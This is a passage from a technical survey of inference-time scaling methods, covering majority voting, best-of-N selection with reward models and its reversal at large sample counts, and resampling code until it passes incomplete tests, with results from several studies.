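If a gate could detect that the leading answer was wrong, returning a different answer would be better than skipping the vote. Ma and Zhang tested this in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), using three open reasoning models on 150 problems from recent mathematics competitions. For each model, they took a majority vote over 16 samples, then collected eight more answers by another method. They replaced the winning answer if at least five of the eight agreed on a different one, and repeated the analysis with thresholds of six, seven and eight.

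The change in accuracy is the number of errors corrected minus the number introduced, divided by the number of cases. Ma and Zhang counted corrected and introduced errors separately, because a method that corrects ten errors and introduces eight has the same net effect as one that corrects two and introduces none.

| Source of the eight answers | Errors corrected and introduced |
|---|---|
| More reasoning by the same model | few of either at thresholds of five and six, no changes at seven or eight |
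| Programs that the same model wrote and the researchers ran | 2.8 corrected and 0.7 introduced per 100 cases at five, 2.6 and none at six |
| A more accurate model | more corrected than introduced at every threshold, from 9.0 corrected per 100 cases at five to 0.5 at eight |
| A less accurate model | more introduced than corrected at five and six, the reverse at seven and eight |

Sampling more reasoning from the same model changed little because the new samples come from the same distribution as the old ones and usually leave the majority answer unchanged. Programs gave the model a different way to reach the answer, and a computer running them can't make the same kind of arithmetic mistakes. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of running the programs, and a program can run without errors while solving the wrong problem.

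Using a stronger model to correct a weaker one helped the weaker model but was a poor use of the extra computation. When either of the two stronger models corrected DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the three, the combination was less accurate than a vote over the stronger model's eight answers alone, so including the weaker model's 16 samples lowered accuracy. Combining the two stronger models had no clear advantage over using the better one alone.

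Choosing a different answer from the original pool can also improve accuracy only to a limited extent. Voting was right in 78.4% of cases, and the 16 samples included a correct answer in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the samples included a correct answer only 43% of the time.

### Reasoning models and frontier models

Bahuguna tried to repeat the GPQA test on three reasoning models through a hosting service but could not afford a fair comparison. One model was unavailable, and the other two often used up their token limit before answering. Althoubi avoided the problem by using open-weight Qwen3 models, which can run with their reasoning stage on or off. He drew eight samples per question in each mode. The table shows how often two wrong answers to the same question matched.

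| Test and model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 77.1% |
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 60.9% | 74.4% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 37.9% | 50.9% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 48.7% |

Reasoning made errors more alike on all five benchmarks and at both model sizes, which makes a wrong answer more likely to win the vote. But it also made errors rarer. The share of questions with fewer than half the samples correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%, averaged over the benchmarks and both sizes. The smallest reduction was a factor of 1.4, for the 8B model on GPQA Diamond. On MATH-500 the two effects roughly offset each other, and voting with eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

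Majority voting changes accuracy little when frontier models already answer nearly every question correctly. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested GPT-5 and seven other reasoning models on the US law school admission test and found no meaningful benefit from majority voting over five samples. With one sample, GPT-5 already answered 98.8% of 1,037 questions correctly.

Agreement among samples is a less reliable sign of a correct answer on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports that at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the GPQA results, and that 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. In a small check with ten samples on each of 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers.

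Some of these errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all rejected the listed answer on six of the 46 questions they shared. Some of the agreement also came from models favoring options in certain positions. When the researcher shuffled the options, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority vote fell from 50% to 29%, though the size of that drop is uncertain because there were only 48 questions.

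A model whose samples nearly always agree should have a fairly flat voting curve, whatever its accuracy, because voting can neither help nor hurt it much. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 95% of the time, for example, a large vote can lower its accuracy on that question by at most five points. None of these studies has measured such a curve for a 2026 frontier model on questions that are hard for it, so the flat curve is still a prediction.

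A wrong answer that wins a majority vote can also persist when the question is reworded. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested whether GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same answers when financial questions were rephrased. The models answered these questions correctly about nine times in ten. A filter that accepted only consistent answers kept 90% of the data and 60% of the errors. If 10% of all answers were wrong, about 7% of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with 40% of the rejected ones. Consistent answers were therefore more likely to be correct, but in 78% of the errors that passed the filter, the model had given the identical wrong answer to every version of the question.

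## Best-of-N with a learned reward model: gains that can reverse

Unlike majority voting, best-of-N can return a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand samples, as long as the reward model scores it highest. But if the reward model scores even one wrong answer higher, best-of-N returns that instead. Drawing more samples makes both correct answers and overrated wrong ones more likely to appear, so accuracy can rise at first and then fall.

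### How a reward model learns to score

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. If the training problems have known answers, developers can sample solutions, label each one right or wrong, and train the model to predict the label. For tasks such as writing or giving advice, they more often show people two responses and record which one they prefer. The training then assumes that people prefer response A to response B with probability

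1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))),

and adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A difference of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and three points to 95%. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

### Early evidence of a reversal

Cobbe and colleagues trained their 2021 verifier on right-or-wrong labels. They sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 grade-school problems and labeled a solution correct if its final answer matched the key, even if the reasoning was flawed. With 100 samples per test problem, a 6-billion-parameter model and a verifier of the same size did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model giving a single answer.

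Accuracy rose up to 400 samples and then started to fall. The researchers suggested that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that fool the verifier. Letting several of the highest-scoring samples vote on the answer improved accuracy. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 samples, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

Such a reversal is harder to measure when quality depends on human preference, because people would have to judge a very large number of responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons, used these smaller models to select answers, and tracked the gold scores of the selected answers.

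The gold score rose and then fell as N increased. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far selection shifts the distribution of returned answers away from ordinary samples. The standard measure of this shift is the KL divergence, which for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N. With d as its square root, the gain in gold score was close to

d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results of a later experiment with up to 60,000.

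Because d grows very slowly with N, from 1.9 at 100 samples to 2.4 at 1,000 and 3.2 at 60,000, the gold score also declines slowly. If it peaked at 100 samples, it would return to its starting level at about five million samples under the formula.

Larger reward models and more training comparisons both improved the gold score, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons taught the reward models almost nothing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much the amount of data matters. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence, the gain can be at most

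σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2aM))),

where σ is the spread of the gold scores and a is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, more samples can't raise this limit, and only more data can. The limit itself rises slowly. With a = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by about 40%.

The proof assumes that gold scores are independent and normally distributed, so comparing some answers gives no information about the others. Real reward models generalize from one answer to another, but the predicted shape still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

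Random error in the learned scores would not by itself explain a decline. Suppose the learned score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting the best of more samples would then still raise the gold score on average, but only half as much as it raises the learned score. Gao and colleagues did see a decline, so the errors must have had some other pattern.

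### The top correct score against the top wrong score

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes how best-of-N gains can reverse on problems with right and wrong answers. If each sample is correct with probability p, N samples contain about pN correct answers and (1 − p)N wrong ones. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong answer. Success therefore depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions, for which average scores can be a poor guide.

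With two samples, the reward model affects the result only if one is correct and the other wrong, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). If it then prefers the correct one with probability q, going from one sample to two changes accuracy by

p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

Accuracy rises at first if q is above one half. For normally distributed scores, this means correct answers have the higher average. With very many samples, the top-scoring answer comes from whichever group, correct or incorrect, has the wider spread, because the gap between its highest scores and the other group's keeps growing. Combining average and spread gives four possible accuracy curves. The last column shows how often Yano and colleagues found each combination in real data.

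| Curve as N grows | Average score of correct answers | Spread of correct answers | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | higher | wider | 18% |
| Loss, then delayed gain | lower | wider | 1% |
| Gain, then loss | higher | narrower | 71% |
| Steady loss | lower | narrower | 10% |

The highest of m draws from a normal distribution is roughly the average plus the standard deviation times √(2 log m). At small N the square root is small and the difference in averages decides the contest. The square root grows without limit, so a difference in spread eventually outweighs any difference in averages. Setting the two top scores equal, and ignoring the difference in group size, gives the turning scale:

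N* = exp((mean gap)² / (2 × (spread gap)²)).

The mean gap is how much higher correct answers score on average, and the spread gap is how much larger the standard deviation of scores is for wrong answers. With a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.4, the exponent is 1/0.32 = 3.125, so N* is about 23. Halving the spread gap to 0.2 makes the exponent 12.5, so N* is about 268,000. A small error in estimating the spreads can therefore change N* by orders of magnitude.

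The turning scale is a rough estimate of the number of samples at which the top wrong score reaches the top correct one. Yano and colleagues found that it agreed well with the best number of samples in their simulations, but accuracy can peak at far fewer samples. The next table gives the accuracy for both examples, calculated without the approximation, assuming that half of all samples are correct and correct scores have a standard deviation of 1.

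| Samples | Spread gap 0.4 (N* = 23) | Spread gap 0.2 (N* = 268,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 61% | 62% |
| 10 | 67% | 75% |
| 100 | 56% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 72% |

In the first example, accuracy peaks at about seven samples and falls slightly, to 65%, by 23 samples. In the second, it peaks at around 100 samples and falls to 62% by 268,000.

Even when best-of-N improves steadily, it improves more slowly than coverage. Yano and colleagues show that when correct answers have the wider spread, best-of-N's failure rate on a single problem falls roughly as a power of N, while the failure rate for pass@k falls exponentially.

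### Real reward models and a rule for stopping

Yano and colleagues tested six reward models on samples that Brown and colleagues had released, 10,000 for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. They compared the scores of correct and wrong answers from Llama 3 8B on GSM8K and MATH and from Pythia-12B on MATH. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18 comparisons, and the scores of wrong answers varied more in 16.

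If scores were exactly normal, best-of-N would eventually fail in the four fifths of cases in the last two rows of the table of curves. Yet for the four reward models with detailed results, overall accuracy was still higher at 8,192 samples than at 32. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, for example, it rose from 33.5% to 39.5%. Many of the predicted declines may begin only at much larger N, or the normal curve may fit extreme scores poorly. When a smaller Skywork model scored Pythia's solutions, the scores for correct answers passed a standard test of normality on 45% of problems, and the scores for wrong answers passed on 23%.

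A system answering a new question doesn't know which samples are correct, so the stopping rule infers the two groups from the scores alone. It works as follows:

1. Draw at least 32 samples and score them.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores. Treat the group with the higher average as correct and the other as wrong.
3. If the lower group has the wider spread, calculate the turning scale. Stop if the number of samples has already reached it, and return the highest-scoring sample.
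4. Otherwise draw another sample and repeat, up to a fixed limit.

The table shows accuracy with a limit of 8,192 samples.

| Reward model | All cases, no stopping | All cases, with the rule | Cases with a reversal, no stopping | Cases with a reversal, with the rule | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
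| Skywork 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Allen Institute 8B | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule cut computation by a fifth to a third and barely reduced accuracy, but where additional samples had lowered accuracy, it recovered only part of the loss. With the smallest Skywork model, accuracy in those cases had been 15.8% at 32 samples. Stopping too late would explain the partial recovery, since the turning scale can lie well beyond the peak.

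The rule also assumes that correct answers score higher on average. When they score lower but have the wider spread, the rule mislabels correct and incorrect answers and may stop just before a delayed gain. This combination occurred in 1.4% of cases. Requiring a gap of at least one point between the two groups' average scores would cut that to 0.4%, and the rule could still act in 57% of cases where stopping should help.

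### Why rare answers cause the trouble

A stopping rule limits the damage by drawing fewer samples. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a system could keep sampling safely if it selected its answer by a different rule. The analysis assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that the reward model's root-mean-square error on the language model's own samples is ε. The scores don't have to be normally distributed.

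A reward model can have a small average error and still lead best-of-N to choose a wrong answer often. Suppose a reward model is accurate except for one wrong answer, which it scores one point too high and ranks above every correct answer. If the language model writes that answer once in 10,000 attempts, the mean squared error is only 0.0001, so ε is 0.01. Best-of-N with 10,000 samples will nevertheless return that answer 63% of the time.

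Huang and colleagues measure performance by how far the expected quality of the returned answer falls short of a chosen standard, such as always answering correctly. Leaving out constant factors, the shortfall for best-of-N is at most

D · log(1/ε) / N + ε√N.

D measures how rarely the model produces good answers, and equals 1/p when each answer is either right or wrong. As N grows, the first term shrinks because the samples are more likely to include a good answer, while the second grows because they are also more likely to include an overrated one. In some examples the shortfall grows in proportion to √N, so the second term isn't just an artifact of the proof.

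No selection method can guarantee a shortfall much smaller than ε√D. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes close to this limit if no answer is much more likely under the standard than under the model, which is a stricter condition than a small D. Otherwise, the smallest shortfall it can guarantee grows as ε to the power 2/3. For an ε of 0.001, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001, again ignoring constants.

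### Limiting how far selection can favor an answer

Huang and colleagues' alternative, inference-time pessimism, caps how often the system can return an answer relative to how often the model generates it. It uses the N scores to set a cutoff, then goes through the samples, accepting each with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff, and returns the first one accepted. A parameter β sets the cap. With β = 0.05, the system returns any given answer at most about 20 times as often as the model generates it. It therefore returns the overrated answer that appears once in 10,000 samples at most about 0.2% of the time, however large N is.

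With the right β and enough samples, this method achieves the best possible guarantee, up to a constant factor. The right β depends on D and ε, which are normally unknown, so developers have to tune it. Huang and colleagues call the method "scaling-monotonic", but accuracy can still fall as N grows. If it starts above the guaranteed level, it can drop as far as that level but no further.

Tests of the method used several 2024 language models and four reward models. The table shows how much selecting from 8,192 samples changed the GSM8K accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The ranges are the reported margins of error.

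| Reward model | Best-of-N | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6% ± 1.1 | +0.9% ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1% ± 1.1 | +5.6% ± 0.9 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1% ± 1.0 | +12.0% ± 0.9 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | +13.1% ± 1.0 | +12.4% ± 0.9 |

Pessimism prevented a loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. The comparison also favors pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but kept N fixed for best-of-N. Many of the differences on other tests were not statistically significant. They suspect this is because every answer in their tests was either right or wrong. In that setting the two measures of rarity coincide, and the theory predicts that best-of-N will do well if N is well chosen.

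### Dropping rare answers before scoring

A simpler safeguard is possible when final answers can match exactly. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) groups the samples by final answer and discards every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold. In the paper's experiments, the method then returned the remaining answer with the highest average score.

On the cookie problem, a threshold of 20% would leave only the answers 3 (three samples) and 6 (two samples). Their average scores are 0.59 and 0.74, so Best-of-Majority would return the correct answer, 6. If the verifier had given the lone answer of 5 a score of 0.95, best-of-N would have returned 5, but Best-of-Majority would already have discarded it. Averaging also reduces the effect of a single high score. If sample 7's score rose to 0.85, best-of-N would return 3, but the average for 3 would rise only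 to 0.63, so Best-of-Majority would still return 6.

The guarantee assumes that the problem has a single best answer, which the model gives with probability p. The threshold should be 3p/4, and N must be at least a sizable multiple of 1/p. With high probability, the best answer then passes the threshold and every answer with probability below p/4 fails. Common answers count heavily in the reward model's average error, so its error on any answer with probability at least p/4 is at most 2ε/√p. The final shortfall is at most about this size, plus the reward model's error on the best answer.

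The system can also submit k answers and count a success if any is right, which divides the part of the shortfall that depends on ε by √k. Di and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this in general by more than a constant factor. They also proved that best-of-N can get worse as N grows, and that voting can fail even with a perfect reward model. Their definition of "scaling-monotonic" requires the shortfall to become arbitrarily small when N is large enough and the reward model is accurate enough, but it allows small declines along the way.

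The experiments tested Qwen3-4B on AIME problems, using 100 to 2,000 samples and a reward model trained for mathematics. Best-of-N tended to lose accuracy as N grew, and voting stayed at a lower level. Best-of-Majority changed little and beat both from 200 samples upward. In most of these runs, its threshold was 0.5% of the samples, so an answer had to appear about ten times in 2,000 samples to pass the filter. The main practical difficulty is choosing the threshold without knowing p. If the threshold is higher than the correct answer's share, the filter removes the correct answer, and drawing more samples does not fix this.

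### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

When every response is different, frequency can't separate good responses from bad ones, and a rare response may be excellent. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that Huang and colleagues' limit is too conservative because it restricts all rare responses, including those the reward model scores accurately. Their method, caution, estimates how unfamiliar each response is and subtracts a corresponding penalty from its score.

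To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. The network learns to do this well for the kind of text it has seen and makes larger errors on other text. The selection score is

reward − λ × (prediction error)²,

with λ setting the strength of the penalty. The training needs sample responses but no labels.

Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 samples per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with OASST. They trained the penalty only on GSM8K responses but also tested it on MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

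| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

Caution greatly reduced the decline but did not remove it. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best, so using the reward scores made results worse. It was important that the small network learned to reproduce the reward model's own representations. When it learned to reproduce the output of a randomly initialized network instead, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 samples never exceeded 74.9%.

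Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-N by a margin that grows at least as fast as √(log N). The proof covers a simplified setting where quality is a linear function of a response's features, and it assumes strong conditions on the reward model and both networks.

Some of the measured gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a laundry problem first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That solution also lacked the required answer format, which ordinary GSM8K responses usually follow. The MATH-500 results are also suspiciously low. In the logs that Bay and Yearick analyzed, a 1-billion-parameter model from the same Llama family averaged 27% on MATH-500 with a single sample, about twice the best accuracy here. Many responses may have been marked wrong because the grader couldn't parse the answer. If so, a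 penalty that favors familiar formats would raise accuracy without selecting better reasoning.

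## Resampling code until it passes incomplete tests

Unlike most other kinds of answer, code can be run, so a system can sample programs from a model until one passes the tests, then return that program. Most test suites try only some of the possible inputs, so the program that passes may still be wrong.

### The limit on one problem

Suppose a model's programs are correct with probability p, and the tests accept a correct program with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Each attempt then produces an accepted correct program with probability pt and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. After a rejection, the loop starts again with the same odds. When it finally returns a program, that program is correct with probability

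pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. A larger budget makes the loop more likely to return a program, but does not make that program more likely to be correct.

If p = 0.1, t = 1 and f = 0.05, the share of accepted programs that are correct is 0.1/0.145, or 69%. If p = 0.5, it is 95%. The tests are equally good in both cases, but the weaker model writes nine wrong programs for every correct one, so more of its mistakes pass the tests. Better tests raise the limit. With f = 0.005, 96% of the weaker model's accepted programs would be correct.

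When the number of attempts is capped at N, the loop sometimes returns nothing. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of returning a correct program as

(pt/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = pt + (1 − p)f.

The first factor is the limit, and the second is the chance that at least one program passes. The next table applies this to the weaker model with f = 0.05.

| Attempts | Coverage | Correct program returned | Wrong program returned |
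|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 37.5% | 16.9% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 54.6% | 24.6% |
| 20 | 87.8% | 66.0% | 29.7% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 68.9% | 31.0% |

With five attempts, the loop does almost as well as it would with perfect tests, but with 50 it falls 31 points short of coverage. A trial with only a few attempts can therefore make incomplete tests look harmless.

Tests may also reject correct programs. This only adds attempts if the tests never accept wrong programs, but otherwise each rejection gives a wrong program another chance to pass first. Lowering t to 0.5 in the example reduces the limit from 69% to 53%.

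### Rechecking programs that had passed

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how often accepted programs are wrong. They used HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, and accepted any program that passed the original tests. They then ran the accepted programs on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many tests to the same problems. For most models, they sampled 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem.

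One problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program found them but cut off their decimals, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another program sorted number words correctly but dropped repeated ones. Some failures are more debatable, such as raising an error for an empty list when the problem does not specify what to do.

Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For some models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. That share limits the accuracy a model can reach through resampling, so these models cannot match a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited samples.

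The formula predicts this pattern even if the tests catch every model's mistakes equally well, since a lower p means more wrong programs for each correct one. Iyengar found that f, the chance that a wrong program passes, is higher for stronger models on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests, perhaps because their wrong programs are closer to being right. Stronger models are still more accurate after resampling because they write fewer wrong programs. If f doubled to 0.1 for the model with p = 0.5, its limit would be 91%, still far above the weaker model's 69%.

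The size of the effect depends on the tests. Stroebl and colleagues traced much of it to programming problems whose tests were poor. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on these problems. Newer benchmarks can be stricter. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) rechecked 216 bug fixes that had passed tests for LiveCodeBench problems but differed from the reference solution, by submitting them to the programming site LeetCode. LeetCode's hidden tests rejected only four, or 1.9%.

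### When a wrong program has a cost

Accuracy in the table above levels off but never falls. It counts returning a wrong program as no worse than returning nothing, though in practice a program with a hidden bug can do more harm. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each outcome a reward: 1 for a correct program, 0 if nothing passed within K attempts, and a penalty for a wrong program that passed. They tried penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and deducted nothing for computation. For each model, they shuffled its 200 programs per HumanEval problem 1,000 times and averaged the reward at every K up to 200.

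On a single problem, this reward either keeps rising with more attempts or falls from the first one, because an accepted program is equally likely to be correct whichever attempt produced it. The reward rises if accepting a program is worthwhile on average. Otherwise, the best number of attempts is zero. Over a mix of problems, the reward can rise and then fall, because the loop solves easy problems within a few attempts and later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong.

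The researchers illustrate this with a simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The model has a success rate of 0.87 on 58% of the problems and 0.13 on the other 42%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The figures below are calculated from these numbers.

| Attempts allowed | Correct program returned | Wrong program returned | Reward, penalty 1 | Reward, penalty 2 |
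|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0.43 | 0.15 |

With a penalty of 1, the best number of attempts is two. With a penalty of 2, it is one, and with a penalty of 10, it is zero. Each rejection also raises the chance that the problem is hard, from 42% before the first attempt to 83% after one rejection and 97% after two. On hard problems, only 37% of accepted programs are correct, so the system should stop early unless the penalty for a mistake is small.

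In the experiments with real programs, the best number of attempts, K, was often below ten. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison, but at lower penalties it varied considerably. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with K for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, which could benefit from many more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference.

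### Eight attempts by a small model

A more recent experiment appears to contradict the claim that weak models cannot catch up. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Coder models of different sizes on four programming benchmarks. For HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the system could run the original tests before choosing a program, and the researchers graded its choice with the larger suites. Stroebl and colleagues divided the tests in essentially the same way. For LiveCodeBench, the system could run the public examples, and for BigCodeBench, it could run a fixed portion of each problem's tests.

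The model wrote all its programs in parallel instead of in a simple loop, and the system returned the passing program with the highest average log-probability per token. If none passed, it returned the most probable program.

| Benchmark | 7B, one attempt | 7B, eight attempts | 32B, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 69.6% | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 82.6% | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.3% | 27.5% | 27.1% |
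| BigCodeBench | 47.9% | 62.7% | 56.6% |

With eight attempts, the 7B model matched the 32B model on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench and clearly beat it on the other two benchmarks. It also needed about a quarter of the memory and finished 1.3 to 5.9 times faster on an Nvidia B200. Generating one program at a time leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle while the chip reads the model's weights from memory. When the chip generates eight programs in parallel, it reads the weights once for all of them.

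Resampling can also compensate for heavy compression. Compressing Qwen3.6-27B from its original 16 bits per weight to about one bit lowered single-attempt accuracy by 2.2 to 8.3 percentage points across the benchmarks, but changed coverage with 50 attempts by no more than 1.5 points. With two to four attempts, the compressed model matched the original's single-attempt accuracy.

### Whether the two results conflict

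The two studies are consistent because the limit depends on the model and the tests. A smaller model can match a larger model's single-attempt accuracy if its limit is above that accuracy. Qwen's 7B model meets this condition on all four benchmarks. This specialized programming model solves 83% of HumanEval+ on its first attempt, compared with about 56% for Llama 3.1 8B in the simplified example. The 32B model was only 2.5 points ahead on that benchmark and 8.3 points ahead on MBPP+.

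Even the smaller Qwen models reach a limit. On MBPP+, the 1.5B model wrote at least one correct program for 84.7% of the problems in 50 attempts, but the system returned a correct program for only 75.4%, less than the 32B model's 77.9% with one attempt. The 3B model reached 77.5%, and going from 32 attempts to 50 contributed only 3% of its total gain. Neither model's score seems likely to rise much with more attempts if the tests stay the same.

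The larger model also improves with several attempts. With 50 attempts each, the 32B model led the 7B model on MBPP+ by 82.9% to 78.6% and on LiveCodeBench by 38.3% to 33.7%. It had a smaller lead on BigCodeBench and was slightly behind on HumanEval+. Retries therefore let a small model replace a single attempt by a large model, but they generally do not make the two models equal when both can retry.

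The main remaining difference is the penalty for mistakes, since Galanti and colleagues counted only correct answers. Their data give a rough estimate of how often the 7B model's chosen program passed the public tests but was wrong. The estimate is the share of problems with at least one program that passed the public tests, minus the share answered correctly, assuming that programs failing those tests are wrong.

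| Attempts | MBPP+, correct | MBPP+, wrong but passed | HumanEval+, correct | HumanEval+, wrong but passed | LiveCodeBench, correct | LiveCodeBench, wrong but passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% | 12% | 82.6% | 5% | 16.3% | 6% |
| 8 | 77.8% | 16% | 89.4% | 5% | 27.5% | 17% |
| 50 | 78.6% | 17% | 90.9% | 5% | 33.7% | 27% |

On HumanEval+, extra attempts added correct programs without adding wrong ones. On MBPP+, going from one attempt to eight added about twice as many correct programs as wrong ones, so it was worthwhile unless the harm from a wrong program was more than about twice the benefit of a correct one. Going from eight to 50 added slightly more wrong programs than correct ones. On LiveCodeBench, where the public examples are a weak check, going from one attempt to eight added roughly equal numbers of correct and wrong programs. A single attempt would have been better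 there if a wrong program's harm exceeded a correct one's benefit.

### Tests that the model writes itself

Developers often have no tests for a new task, so Galanti and colleagues also had the model write its own. A selection method called CodeT then grouped programs that behaved alike on these tests and chose one based on the agreement between programs and tests. With eight attempts, a 4-bit version of the 7B model scored between 1.1 and 3.9 points below the 32B model's single attempt. The results that matched or beat the larger model at eight attempts all used the benchmarks' own tests.

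The researchers gave the uncompressed 7B model up to 500 attempts per problem to find out what limited selection. They compared CodeT with an ideal selector that made the best choice for every pattern of test results but could not distinguish between programs with the same pattern.

| Benchmark | CodeT | Ideal selector with the same tests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 84.2% | 90.7% |
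| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 88.5% | 93.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 34.0% | 42.9% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 61.7% | 80.3% |

In separate runs with 50 attempts, CodeT had done as well as it did with 500, or slightly better. On BigCodeBench, most of the gap between CodeT's accuracy and coverage comes from the tests, which often give correct and wrong programs identical results. On LiveCodeBench, low coverage is the main limit on its accuracy. Having the 32B model write the tests changed CodeT's accuracy by only 0.5 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 on HumanEval+.

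A model can also repeat the same misunderstanding in its program and its tests. *Verification Trap* (2026) added a false statement to programming prompts, saying the input list was already sorted. Models then wrote fewer tests with unsorted lists, the inputs that could have exposed programs relying on the false statement.

### Choosing how strict to be

A fixed test suite has one value of t and one of f for each problem. If the verifier gives a score instead of a pass or fail, a developer can choose the score threshold for accepting an answer. With a higher threshold, the verifier accepts fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. Plotting t against f for every threshold gives the verifier's ROC curve. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that p and this curve together determine accuracy on a problem, both for accept-or-reject sampling and for best-of-N.

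Accept-or-reject sampling draws answers until one reaches the threshold. Its accuracy is the same pt/(pt + (1 − p)f) as before, and it needs 1/(pt + (1 − p)f) samples on average. A developer with more computation available can raise the threshold. As the threshold rises, t and f usually both approach zero, and accuracy approaches a limit set by the ratio t/f. A ratio of 20 with p = 0.1 again gives 69%. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%. Best-of-N accuracy approaches the same limit as N grows.

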